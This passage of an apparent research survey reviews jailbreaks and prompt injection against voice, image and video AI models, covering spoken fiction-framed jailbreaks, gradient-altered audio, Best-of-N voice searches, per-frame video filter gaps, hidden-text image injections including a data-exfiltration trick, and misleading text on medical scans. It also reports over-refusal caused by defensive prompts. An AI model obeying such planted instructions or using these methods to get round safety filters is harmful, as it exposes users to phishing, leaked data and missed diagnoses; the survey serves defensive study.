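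Three stories, each tried on all 30 questions, succeeded in 70 of 90 attempts, or 77.8%. The rate was highest for fraud, at 93.3%, and lowest for pornography, at 46.7%. One of the stories worked equally often in Chinese and in English.

The paper reports that the success rate rose from 3.3% to 77.8%, but 23.3% is a fairer starting point because a user can reach it by asking plainly. The rise is still large, and the story seems to account for most of it. One story succeeded on 73.3% of the questions when used in full, but on only 30.0% when the team kept only the reworded request.

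In this study, a jailbreak succeeded if the reply answered the question, whether or not the answer would help a criminal. The bank robbery plan printed in the paper as an example reads like the outline of a heist film, with a getaway driver and a lookout. When the same story led up to a question about a chemical weapon, ChatGPT refused.

Jailbreaks based on fiction and role play were also familiar from typed chat. The study doesn't compare the spoken stories with typed versions, so it can't show that speaking them made a difference. If the app was transcribing every word, speaking probably made very little difference.

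### The same prompts typed and spoken

The June study did compare the two. It used 40 harmful requests, ten from each of four categories, and tested each in five versions: the plain request and one rewrite from each of four attack methods. The researchers converted all 200 texts to speech and judged ChatGPT's replies by hand. The table gives the success rates averaged across the four categories.

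| Version of the request | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 0 |
| GCG, an optimised string | 2.5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN, an automatically evolved prompt | 5 | 0 |
| PAP, a persuasive rewording | 87.5 | 80 |
| BAP, the text half of an image-and-text attack | 90 | 85 |

The researchers say that GCG and AutoDAN failed in speech because the audio lost symbols and other parts of the text that those attacks depend on. This is plausible, but both methods had hardly worked as text either. GCG succeeded with only one typed request out of 40, so its success rate could barely fall when the requests were spoken.

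Attacks that used ordinary persuasive language were nearly as effective spoken as typed. Out of 40 requests, the spoken versions succeeded on three fewer for PAP and two fewer for BAP. The paper's text gives a higher typed figure for BAP in one category than its table does, which would raise the BAP difference to four. Some of the gap may also come from the back-and-forth of spoken conversation. In voice mode, ChatGPT sometimes said "Sure" and asked for more details, but the researchers had designed every attack as a single message.

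*Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* found that a well-worded typed jailbreak also worked when played to the app as audio, which is hardly surprising for a cascaded system. This result supports a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that audio "opens up new attack vectors".

### How OpenAI tested the new voice

The earliest published tests of the speech-native system came from OpenAI. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, describes work with more than 100 external red teamers, outsiders invited to look for weaknesses before a release. They spoke 45 languages between them and worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

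| Phase | Testers | What they tested | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early models that accepted text and audio | One exchange |
| 2 | 30 | Models with early safeguards and image input | One or several exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later models with improved safeguards | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates in the iPhone app, with audio and video input | Several exchanges in real time |

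The four groups add up to 170, so some people presumably took part in more than one phase. The testers used an internal OpenAI tool in the first three phases. Only the last phase resembled the product customers would get, with real-time turn-taking. OpenAI describes the kinds of problems the testers found and used their data to design quantitative tests, but it doesn't report what share of their attacks succeeded.

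Testers did get the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that its text models had the same weakness, though some testers worried that an emotional or emphatic voice would make the falsehoods more convincing.

### Refusals in text and speech

To compare text with speech, OpenAI reused safety tests it had written for text. It converted each prompt to audio for GPT-4o with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, and used a classifier to score a transcript of the spoken reply. OpenAI published the results in a PDF and on a web page, but the two versions differ.

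| Measure | Where it appears | Text (%) | Audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | PDF, main table | 95 | 93 |
| Replies that were not unsafe | PDF appendix and web page | 99 | 100 |
| Harmless requests not refused | PDF, main table | 81 | 82 |
| Harmless requests not refused | PDF appendix and web page | 89 | 91 |

Neither the PDF nor the web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains why their figures differ. The difference matters for judging the model's absolute level of safety, because the main table in the PDF implies unsafe replies to 7% of spoken prompts, while the web version implies almost none. It matters less for comparing text with speech, where the gap is two points or less in both sets of figures.

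OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained for text carried over to audio. In the open VLMs of 2023, text refusals mostly had not carried over to images. Speech may be an easier case because a spoken request contains the same words in the same order as a typed one, while a photograph can express part of a request without words.

But we can't tell from this test whether training on text alone is enough, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on audio conversations, including examples of requests it should refuse only in voice mode. The card also doesn't specify whether the converted prompts contained jailbreaks or only direct requests. A model can refuse nearly every direct request and still answer the same request inside a story, as the cascaded system often did in Shen and colleagues' tests.

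### What synthetic speech leaves out

Synthetic speech is clear, has no unfinished sentences and doesn't sound angry. Shen and colleagues also played their recordings at a constant volume in a quiet room. These choices make an experiment easy to repeat, but real users hesitate, interrupt, and talk in noisy places such as cars and kitchens.

OpenAI acknowledges that its converted tests might miss intonation, emotional tone, background noise and people talking over each other. It left out or rewrote material that sounds awkward when read aloud, such as equations. Scoring only the transcript of a reply also ignores any sound effects or changes of voice in the audio.

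In a separate test that partly covered accents, OpenAI repeated its safety tests with 27 recorded voices from speakers in a wide range of countries and found no variation in the model's behaviour. All the recordings were in English, so the test doesn't cover accents in other languages.

The only evidence on noise and interruptions is anecdotal. OpenAI saw signs that the model became less robust on safety when the incoming audio was low quality, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking, deliberately or not. OpenAI gives no rates for these failures and lists them among the problems whose remedies were missing or at an early stage. The lack of rates is a serious omission because easy interruption was one of the main attractions of the new voice mode.

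### Safeguards around the voice

A model that generates sound directly can, in principle, speak in anybody's voice. OpenAI worried that a fraudster could give GPT-4o a clip of someone and ask it to speak like that person, so the company trained the model to use only preset voices that it had made with actors. The limited release had four of these voices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus*.

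A separate classifier checks the output as the model produces it and stops the conversation if the voice doesn't match. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. Its precision was 96% in English, so about one alarm in 25 was false. In other languages it was 95%, and OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier ended more of those conversations than necessary.

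OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. The model may still name Abraham Lincoln as the source when someone recites "four score and seven years ago", but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says something ordinary. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to permitted questions from 70% to 83%.

The 98% figure deserves some caution, since GPT-4V's similar refusal rate for photographs fell when Wu and colleagues reworded the requests.

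Questions about a speaker's personal traits were harder. The model was supposed to refuse to guess someone's intelligence or religion from a recording, but answer cautiously about their accent. It behaved correctly 84% of the time, up from 60%.

To check for harmful content, OpenAI transcribes both sides of the conversation and runs its existing text moderation classifier on the transcript. If the classifier finds content in certain severe categories, the system blocks the output. It also blocks replies to requests for erotic or violent speech.

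Reusing a tested filter this way was sensible, and later research gives it some support. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that spoken versions of text jailbreaks work particularly well on systems without a transcription stage that can be inspected. But a transcript contains only words. OpenAI says it did not design the filters for erotic and violent speech to cover sounds such as screams or gunshots, although there was some evidence that GPT-4o refused to make sound effects anyway.

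### When the model imitated a tester

Much of the press attention to the system card went to what OpenAI calls unintentional voice generation, which wasn't a jailbreak. In a recording that OpenAI published, GPT-4o suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI says this was rare.

The imitation was an accidental malfunction. OpenAI linked some cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, which a cough or a noisy car could produce. A plausible explanation is that the model, whose basic function is to continue a conversation, produced the user's part as well as its own, but OpenAI doesn't make this claim.

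The incident is still relevant to security because it showed that GPT-4o could imitate a stranger after hearing them only in conversation. The tester triggered the imitation by accident, but an attacker might try to do so deliberately. Training alone hadn't removed the ability, so OpenAI relied on the voice classifier to stop the conversation when the model imitated someone.

The incident was also unrelated to Scarlett Johansson's complaint about ChatGPT's "Sky" voice, which OpenAI paused on 19 May 2024 after she raised concerns. 9to5Google (2024) attributed the decision to Sky's resemblance to her. Sky was one of the preset voices OpenAI had chosen, whereas the tester's voice appeared because the model departed from those presets.

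### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has revealed much more about open speech models than about commercial voice products. Feng and colleagues used synthetic speech to put 100 harmful requests to ten open models and had a language model judge the replies. The models gave unsafe replies to 7.1% of the plain requests. The rate rose to 17.6% for explicit jailbreaks and 37.6% for requests set in fiction or role play.

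Two years after Shen and colleagues' study, fiction was still the most effective attack that relied only on wording. This time, however, explicit jailbreaks did better than plain requests, probably because the open models received complete recordings, which a pause couldn't cut short, and had no commercial filter trained on well-known prompts.

Feng and colleagues also tried adding a defensive instruction to the models' system prompts. This cut the success rate of the fiction attack to 9.7%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests, up from 17.1%.

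None of the ten models was a commercial product, but the survey cites Yang and colleagues, who found that dialogues with several speakers could jailbreak both closed and open models. That result doesn't show how often the same attack would work against a finished voice service, where a transcript filter and a voice classifier may stop the reply.

None of these sources gives an independent figure for how often spoken jailbreaks worked on Advanced Voice Mode as people used it from 2024 to 2026. The two 2024 studies came out before subscribers had it, and Feng and colleagues tested only open models. OpenAI's card reports high refusal rates for the released system, but not how often deliberate attempts to break it succeeded.

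In July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time (Quartz, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the voice model passes harder questions to a text model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits for the result.

The early figures are therefore a poor guide to how well ChatGPT's voice resists jailbreaks today. In the new design, either the voice model or GPT-5.5 behind it may answer a spoken request, and the two may not refuse the same things. To find out, outside researchers would have to test the finished product with the same requests in writing and in speech, and include the noise and interruptions that the 2024 tests mostly left out.

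## Altered audio and video as routes of attack

The spoken jailbreaks researchers tried on ChatGPT in 2024 depended on wording, and most would probably have worked equally well as typed text. But a recording contains more than words. An attacker can speak a request that the model would refuse in writing, change the delivery, such as the accent or speed, or use gradients to alter the waveform, as Qi and colleagues did with pixels. Anyone with a speech synthesiser can change the delivery, while the gradient attack requires white-box access to the model.

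### Speaking a request instead of typing it

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (October 2024), Yang, Qu and colleagues put the same questions to five models in writing and in speech. Four were open: Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN. The fifth was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they could access only as ordinary customers. They took 350 questions from the FigStep set, excluding those on professional advice, and used a speech synthesiser for the spoken versions. They asked each question five times and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

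The spoken questions came with a typed instruction to give detailed steps for the question in the audio. For a fair comparison, the team also typed the questions with nearly the same instruction. The first three columns give the percentage of tries that produced a harmful answer, and the last gives the percentage of questions that produced a harmful answer at least once in five tries.

| Model | Typed question | Typed, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction | Spoken, any of five tries |
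|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5 | 19.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6 | 10.9 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| SALMONN, 7B | 24.0 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| SALMONN, 13B | 38.9 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 69.14% is the average of the last column for the four open models. Per try, the average is 51.4%.

Speech made a large difference only on the two Qwen models. SALMONN contains Vicuna and already refused few harmful questions, so speech could not reduce its refusals much. Even on Qwen2-Audio, speech was only part of the cause. When that model received a spoken question with no typed text, it gave harmful answers in 10.1% of tries, not far above the 6.6% for typed questions alone. Adding a harmless typed instruction to the spoken question raised the rate to 28.1%. FigStep had shown the same pattern with pictures.

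Sound without words also affected refusals. Attaching a few seconds of silence or random noise to typed harmful questions changed the share that Qwen-Audio answered by up to 32.6 percentage points. A blank image had a similar effect on the early LLaVA.

Gemini refused nearly everything in this test. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of input from the start and Google's separate safety filter may have helped, but they couldn't tell how much each contributed. But splitting a request between speech and text got past Gemini's safeguards for 70.7% of 50 questions in five tries, compared with 27.3% when all parts of the split request were typed.

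Speech seems to weaken some models' refusals, but it also makes the more elaborate text jailbreaks less effective. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had a synthesiser read text jailbreaks aloud. These succeeded 42.7% of the time on text-only models but only 9.1% on speech-native ones, although they still worked on cascaded systems. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, who used short, plain questions, whereas many text jailbreaks are long and depend on exact wording or odd symbols.

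### Changes too faint to notice

The first study to attack speech-native models with gradients came from Amazon in May 2024. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built four such models on two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral, and trained them to refuse harmful spoken requests. Fifteen people read out 180 harmful questions, which the team saved at two sampling rates to make 360 recordings. The white-box attack adjusted each recording in up to 100 steps to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. An attack counted as successful only if Claude 2.1 judged the reply both unsafe and relevant to the question.

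The attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally handled safely. The changes were tiny, as the team's measure of loudness shows:

ratio in decibels = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the change)

The average was between 62 and 68 decibels. At 60 decibels, the original speech has a million times the energy of the change.

Random noise at 60 decibels succeeded on at most 5% of recordings, so the optimisation mattered. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because the attack stopped as soon as the judge counted a success, which gave each recording up to 100 chances, while the random noise had three.

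Like the image attacks, these audio attacks transferred poorly between models. Recordings altered for one of Amazon's models jailbroke another between 0% and 19.5% of the time, even though the models had similar designs and training data. On SpeechGPT, an open model from another group, recordings altered for two of Amazon's models succeeded 6.3% and 10.4% of the time. Random noise succeeded more often, at 20.3% and 22.2% for the two levels tested.

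Allowing for the number of tries, the optimised changes and the random noise did about equally well on SpeechGPT, so there is still no sign of useful transfer. The optimised changes appear to have done worse because the noise again had three tries per recording. If the tries were independent, 20.3% over three tries corresponds to about 7% per try, and 22.2% to about 8%.

Peri and colleagues also used noise as a defence. Adding faint random noise to every incoming recording cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to between 3% and 8%. Louder noise cut it to 2.5% or less. In the team's test of 100 harmless questions, the share of useful answers fell by 7 to 12 percentage points, though the team describes the effect on helpfulness as minimal.

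An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. On one model, such an attacker still succeeded 68.2% of the time within 100 steps, but had to make the changes much louder. They averaged a tenth of the speech's energy (a ratio of 10 decibels), which people would hear. The defence therefore protects an honest user whose recording someone else has altered, but it won't stop a user who is attacking the chatbot and doesn't mind audible changes.

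### Why sound can be harder to attack than a picture

A ten-second recording with 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 values, about as many as the 150,528 in an image for MiniGPT-4. The main difficulty with audio is that spoken requests vary in length, while all images for MiniGPT-4 have the same size, so a change fitted to one recording may not line up with another. Peri and colleagues tried reusing changes by cutting or repeating them to fit a new question. Even with ten different changes tried on each question, they succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time.

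Another obstacle is that some speech-native models turn sound into discrete tokens. SpeechGPT has a fixed list of typical sounds, and it replaces each slice of a recording with the nearest one:

token(x) = the i that minimises ‖x − cᵢ‖²

Here x is the list of features the encoder computes for the slice, and cᵢ is the i-th entry in the fixed list. As with Chameleon, the attacker can't compute a gradient through this rounding.

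In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) split the search for an attack in two, because converting audio into discrete tokens blocks the gradient. They first looked for a sequence of audio tokens that would make the model comply, ignoring how it would sound. They then adjusted the waveform until the encoder's features for each slice were close to the codebook entry for the wanted token and far from the other entries. This second search has a gradient because the distances to fixed entries change smoothly with the waveform.

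They also had to choose a target reply to suit each model, since SpeechGPT often repeats a question before answering it, while Qwen2-Audio tends to answer at once. They asked each model a harmless version of the request and used the form of its reply as the target. To disguise the added noise, they used a sound classifier to make it resemble a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner.

Kang and colleagues' white-box targets were SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni. Across the models they tested, they report an average success rate 40% higher than that of the methods they compared theirs with, which included text attacks read aloud. They present rounding to tokens as a general feature of audio models, but Chen and colleagues classify Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni as models that use continuous features. If that is right, only SpeechGPT had the problem that the two-part search solves.

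In AdvWave's most striking result, Kang and colleagues report near-perfect success against the speech version of GPT-4o, with fewer than 30 queries per request. For this black-box attack, a language model repeatedly reworded the request, using role play and persuasion, and a synthesiser read each version aloud. The result is evidence that persuasive wording works in speech when the attacker can keep revising it. Because the attack didn't alter the waveform, it doesn't show that optimised sound can defeat a commercial model.

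Playing a recording through a loudspeaker adds a further complication, because the microphone also picks up echoes from the room:

y(t) = Σₖ r(k) · x(t − k)

x is the sound that the loudspeaker plays, y is what reaches the microphone, and r(k) is the strength of the echo that arrives k samples late. The function r is different in every room, and the echoes can blur a carefully fitted change. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised their audio on many simulated rooms at once, looking for changes that would survive in most of them.

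Researchers put the altered sound after the request instead of on top of it, so that it didn't need to match the request's length. They also optimised one sound on several requests so that it would work on new ones. This made possible a different kind of attack, in which the attacker doesn't control what the user says and can only play a sound when the user has finished speaking.

Chen and colleagues tested ten speech-native models, using the weights of open ones to build the attacks. The table gives their success rates.

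| Test | Attacker controls the whole input | Attacker only adds sound after a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Sound built for one request | At least 46% | Nearly 100% |
| One sound for many requests | At least 87% | At least 76% |
| Played over the air | 88% | 70% |
| Transfer to GPT-4o-Audio | Resistant | 13% to 34% |

Oddly, the minimum is higher for one sound that has to work on many requests than for sounds built for a single request, but the two rows may cover different sets of models. The GPT-4o-Audio result is more important because optimised sound transferred to a commercial model, though at a much lower rate than on the open ones. Some of the disguised recordings also got past Llama Guard 3.

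### Changing the delivery and trying again

A model may refuse a request spoken in one voice and answer the same request in another. The survey by Feng and colleagues cites research in which synthetic non-native accents got past refusals more often than native ones. It also cites other work in which moderate emotion in a voice raised the attack's success rate. An attacker can try many voices without knowing in advance which will work.

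*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes, Price and colleagues, developed input alteration into a general method of attack for text, images and audio. The attacker submits N randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if any of them gets the forbidden answer. The method needs no gradients or access to the model's weights.

For independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is again:

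1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Take an invented model that gives in to 2% of tries. If every request is equally hard, the attack's success rate climbs quickly. But suppose instead that a fifth of the requests succeed 9.6% of the time and the rest only 0.1% of the time. The average per try is still 2%, yet the curve looks quite different:

| Number of tries | All requests at 2% | Mixed requests averaging 2% |
|---|---|---|
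| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 23.8% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 27.6% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 34.5% |

In the mixed case, nearly all the easy requests succeed within the first 50 tries. After that, most tries go to requests that rarely succeed.

The results of Yang and colleagues show this effect in real models. They used the same recording of each question for every try, but the replies differed because the models chose their words with some randomness. Qwen-Audio gave a harmful answer in 56.7% of tries. If all the questions had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have given a harmful answer to 98.5% of the questions at least once in five tries, but it did so for only 77.2%. For Qwen2-Audio, the same assumptions give 80.8%, but the measured figure was 56.7%. The models evidently refused or misunderstood some questions almost every time.

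Random changes to a recording also depart from the formula, because they don't all have the same chance of success. For example, changing the speed may have no effect on a model that a particular accent can jailbreak. We therefore can't safely predict the result of 1,000 tries by measuring one and applying the formula.

False positives by the judge inflate the measured success rate more as the number of tries grows. If a judge independently misclassifies 1% of harmless replies as harmful, about 63% of requests will seem to have been jailbroken after 100 tries, even if the model refused every time. Hughes and colleagues had a procedure for reducing false positives, and any study that allows many tries per request needs one.

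### Ten open models under the same conditions

Most of these studies used different models, questions and judges, so their success rates aren't comparable. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their May 2026 tests of ten open models. They tried attacks that relied only on wording, such as fiction, and two versions of Best-of-N with 20 tries each. One version used a synthesiser to vary the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed of the voice. The other altered a finished English recording's pitch, tempo, echo, background noise and similar features. The team used speech recognition to check that the words remained intelligible.

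They repeated the attacks with their defensive instruction and with VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the audio before the model receives it. The table gives average success rates, and the last row shows what share of 100 harmless requests the models refused.

| Attack | No defence (%) | VoiceShield (%) | Defensive instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
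| Explicit jailbreak | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Fiction or role play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Best of 20 voices | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Best of 20 processed recordings | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

Varying the voice was the most successful attack, but attackers got 20 tries per request with it and only one with a fictional story. Trying 20 different stories might work even better.

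Feng and colleagues' name for this attack, "acoustic", is also somewhat misleading, because the attack changes the language as well as the sound. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. The rest were translations into nine other languages, and a model may refuse less reliably in some of those, whether the request is typed or spoken. Results from two models suggest that this matters. Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain requests. Their rates were only 3% and 1% with 20 processed English recordings, but rose to 44% and 24% with 20 voices. The team didn't test accents or emotions separately from language, so it's unclear how much of the 45.8% comes from the way a request sounds.

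VoiceShield stopped almost all explicit jailbreaks but hardly affected the search over voices. The filter adds only 0.14 seconds to a request and may still be useful against people who copy a known jailbreak, but it nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that went unanswered.

The defensive instruction worked better against nearly every attack, but it raised refusals of harmless requests the most. The 46.1% figure probably overstates the inconvenience to most users, because some of the harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects, such as a story in which a character takes heroin. Someone asking for a recipe would presumably be refused less often, but a novelist or a nurse could be affected about as much as the figure suggests.

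The instruction's effects also varied widely between models. MiDashengLM had the best trade-off: the instruction cut the voice attack's success rate from 60% to 23%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. On Voxtral Small, those refusals rose from 1% to 51%. The instruction also made some attacks more successful. The voice attack's success rate rose from 12% to 22% on the smaller MOSS-Audio model, and hiding a request among harmless tasks worked 50% of the time on Voxtral Small with the instruction, compared with 39% without it.

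Repeated tries take the attacker more time. Preparing, submitting and judging a plain request took 3.3 seconds, compared with 11.9 for one framed as fiction and 74.8 for one tried in 20 voices. Feng and colleagues conclude that fiction is the more practical attack, and that the search over voices is better for measuring a model's worst-case performance. But 75 seconds would hardly deter someone who badly wants an answer. A limit on refused requests per account would probably deter them more, though none of the ten models had one because the team ran them on its own computers.

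### Meaning spread across video frames

A video is a sequence of images, often with sound, and every attack on images or audio can in principle appear in it. Time adds a further problem. Suppose that a moderation filter gives each frame fₜ a score h(fₜ) for how harmful it looks, and blocks the video if any frame scores above a limit τ:

block if h(fₜ) > τ for any t

A multimodal model bases its answer on all the frames of a video together, so a filter that scores each frame separately can score every one correctly and still miss what the video means. No single frame contains the request if a sentence appears one word at a time, or if a process is recognisable only from the order of its steps. Similarly, a check on the picture alone can miss a request that a user has divided between picture and text.

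Lowering the filter's limit for single frames would block many innocent videos, since a frame of someone holding a kitchen knife usually comes from a cooking lesson. A better filter would examine the whole sequence, but this takes more computation. It would also need to check the frames that the model processes. A model that samples 32 frames from a one-minute video at 30 frames per second uses fewer than 2% of the 1,800 frames.

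*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a June 2025 survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues, contains much less evidence about video than about still images or speech. Its table of adversarial attacks has 25 entries, most of them on speech recognition and only two on language models that take video. FMM-Attack is a white-box attack on Video-ChatGPT. I2V-MLLM is a black-box attack on video question answering, built to transfer between models. Like the study of Bard, it concerns wrong answers rather than jailbreaks.

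Other researchers have worked on video jailbreaks directly. VideoJail is an attack, and Video-SafetyBench tests how models respond to harmful combinations of video and text. Wen and colleagues list the lack of jailbreak-specific defences as an open problem for both audio and video. Checks on single frames can miss a harmful sequence, but we can't infer from this how often that happens with the filters companies use.

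## Instructions planted in images and sounds, from chatbots to agents

In indirect prompt injection, the person who shows the model an altered picture or recording is an honest user rather than the attacker.

In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues pointed out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that planted instructions can reach even a chatbot with no internet access, because the user gives it the image or recording. An attacker might email a picture as part of a marketing campaign, put an altered photograph in a CV or send a voice message, and then wait for someone to ask a chatbot about it.

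### Forced replies and poisoned conversations

The team worked with LLaVA and PandaGPT, an open model that accepts sound as well as pictures. Their simplest idea was to write the instruction on the picture or speak it over the recording, but neither model responded to it. They also considered altering an image until the encoder's numbers for it matched those of a written instruction, but this failed because the encoder and the word embeddings come from different networks that were not trained to produce matching numbers.

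The team succeeded with a gradient search like the one Qi and colleagues had used, using the attacker's chosen text as the target. The attacker can't know what the user will type, so the team assumed the user would ask for a description of the image or sound.

In a forced-output attack, the attacker alters an image or sound so that the model replies with the attacker's message, but the attack determines only that one reply. For example, one altered audio clip made PandaGPT answer with a phishing message meant to lure the user to a malicious website.

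Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe dialog poisoning, an attack that affects the rest of the conversation. The image is designed to make the model state that it will always follow a certain instruction. Chatbot software sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every new message, so that statement remains part of the model's input. One such image made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and another made it keep mentioning a cow while still answering questions about the picture correctly.

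The announcement is also the attack's weak point, because the user can read it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack isn't stealthy. They set no limit on how much they changed each picture, and they needed the model's weights. They reported examples rather than success rates, so the paper shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

A year later, some of the same researchers published an attack without the announcement. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write questions about a picture and answers with a chosen slant, then optimised the picture so that an open model would give similar answers. Altering a stock chart, for example, made LLaVA describe the share price optimistically or pessimistically. The user still gets a sensible answer to the question, so they have little reason to suspect anything.

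The researchers tried twelve objectives, including political bias, spam and a change of language. Some images worked better than typed instructions. For example, LLaVA did not follow a written instruction to answer in Spanish or French, but an altered image made it answer in those languages. The researchers conjecture that the image restored abilities of the underlying language model that LLaVA's own training had made unavailable.

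### Hidden text and GPT-4V

GPT-4V could read text in images, so attackers could plant an instruction by writing it in an image, without using gradients. Users posted examples within weeks of the model's release, and *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected several on 14 October. In the simplest, Meet Patel asked GPT-4V to describe an image on which he had written an instruction to stop describing it and say hello, and the model replied "Hello".

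Riley Goodside uploaded an image to GPT-4V that looked like a blank white square and asked what it said. Off-white letters on the white background instructed the model to say it didn't know and to mention a 10% off sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain, and GPT-4V did so. The difference in shade was too slight for people to notice but was present in the pixel values that the model processes. Goodside presented the picture as a possible web page background, according to DailyAI. Daniel Feldman tried a similar trick with an image of a résumé, as The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* reported.

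Johann Rehberger's example was more worrying because it leaked data. His cartoon contained written instructions for GPT-4V to summarise the conversation and put the summary into the web address of an image on his server. To display that image, ChatGPT had to request the address, which sent the summary to Rehberger's server, where it appeared in the log.

Willison had assumed that OpenAI would block such images, since Rehberger had reported the problem in April. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found the same leak using typed text. Willison (2023) later updated his note on that finding to say that OpenAI began to mitigate the leak in December 2023.

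These are single demonstrations, so they can't show how often GPT-4V would have followed such text. They do show why OpenAI's filter for text in images was poorly suited to the problem, since text about a cosmetics sale contains nothing prohibited. Willison's explanation is that language models are gullible. They are useful because they follow instructions, but they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from anyone else's.

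### Medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured how often planted text could make a model overlook a cancer. They used 18 images with confirmed malignant lesions: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They asked each model to describe the image and planted an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy.

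The researchers put this instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. The text in the images was large and clear, very faint, or tiny. The study was a simulation with anonymised images. The table gives the share of lesions each model missed.

| Model | No planted instruction (%) | Planted instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
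| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The second column combines typed instructions with those in images, so it doesn't measure image attacks alone. The models were also bad at interpreting these images. They named the organ correctly only 59% to 80% of the time, and GPT-4o missed more than a fifth of the lesions even without an attack.

Faint and tiny text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% with clear text to 14% with faint text. That is lower than its miss rate with no attack, which suggests that these smaller groups are noisy.

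The team also tried adding instructions about ethical behaviour and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. With the ethical instructions, the attack's success rate against it fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

An attacker would have to alter the scan before the model receives it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest this could happen through an outside imaging provider or a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could perhaps retouch the tumour instead, but adding a line of text requires no knowledge of what a tumour looks like.

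In July 2026 a related team extended the work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). They tested four models on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a surgical sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when misleading text appeared early in the clip, and to 50% when the text stayed throughout. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 44% and 24%, respectively, in the same two conditions.

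Overlaid text that denied visible bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%, and text that claimed bleeding where there was none lowered it from 90% to 67%. Gemini's output sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the video. The tests used only ten clips for each kind of false text, and all four models are now at least a generation old.

### What changes when a model can act

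A surgeon or radiologist can still disagree with a wrong answer. An agent's answer may take effect before anyone reads it. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, break down how an agent that operates a computer gets from a picture to an action:

1. **Screenshot.** The agent captures the screen, including any advertisement, wallpaper or social media post that happens to be on it.
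2. **Interpretation.** A program called a screen parser numbers the buttons and other elements and describes them in text. The VLM receives this description with the marked-up screenshot, the user's request and a record of earlier steps.
3. **Chosen action.** The VLM writes a plan and one or more commands in a fixed format, such as an instruction to press the enter key.
4. **Consequence.** Ordinary software extracts the commands and executes them. The agent then takes another screenshot and starts again.

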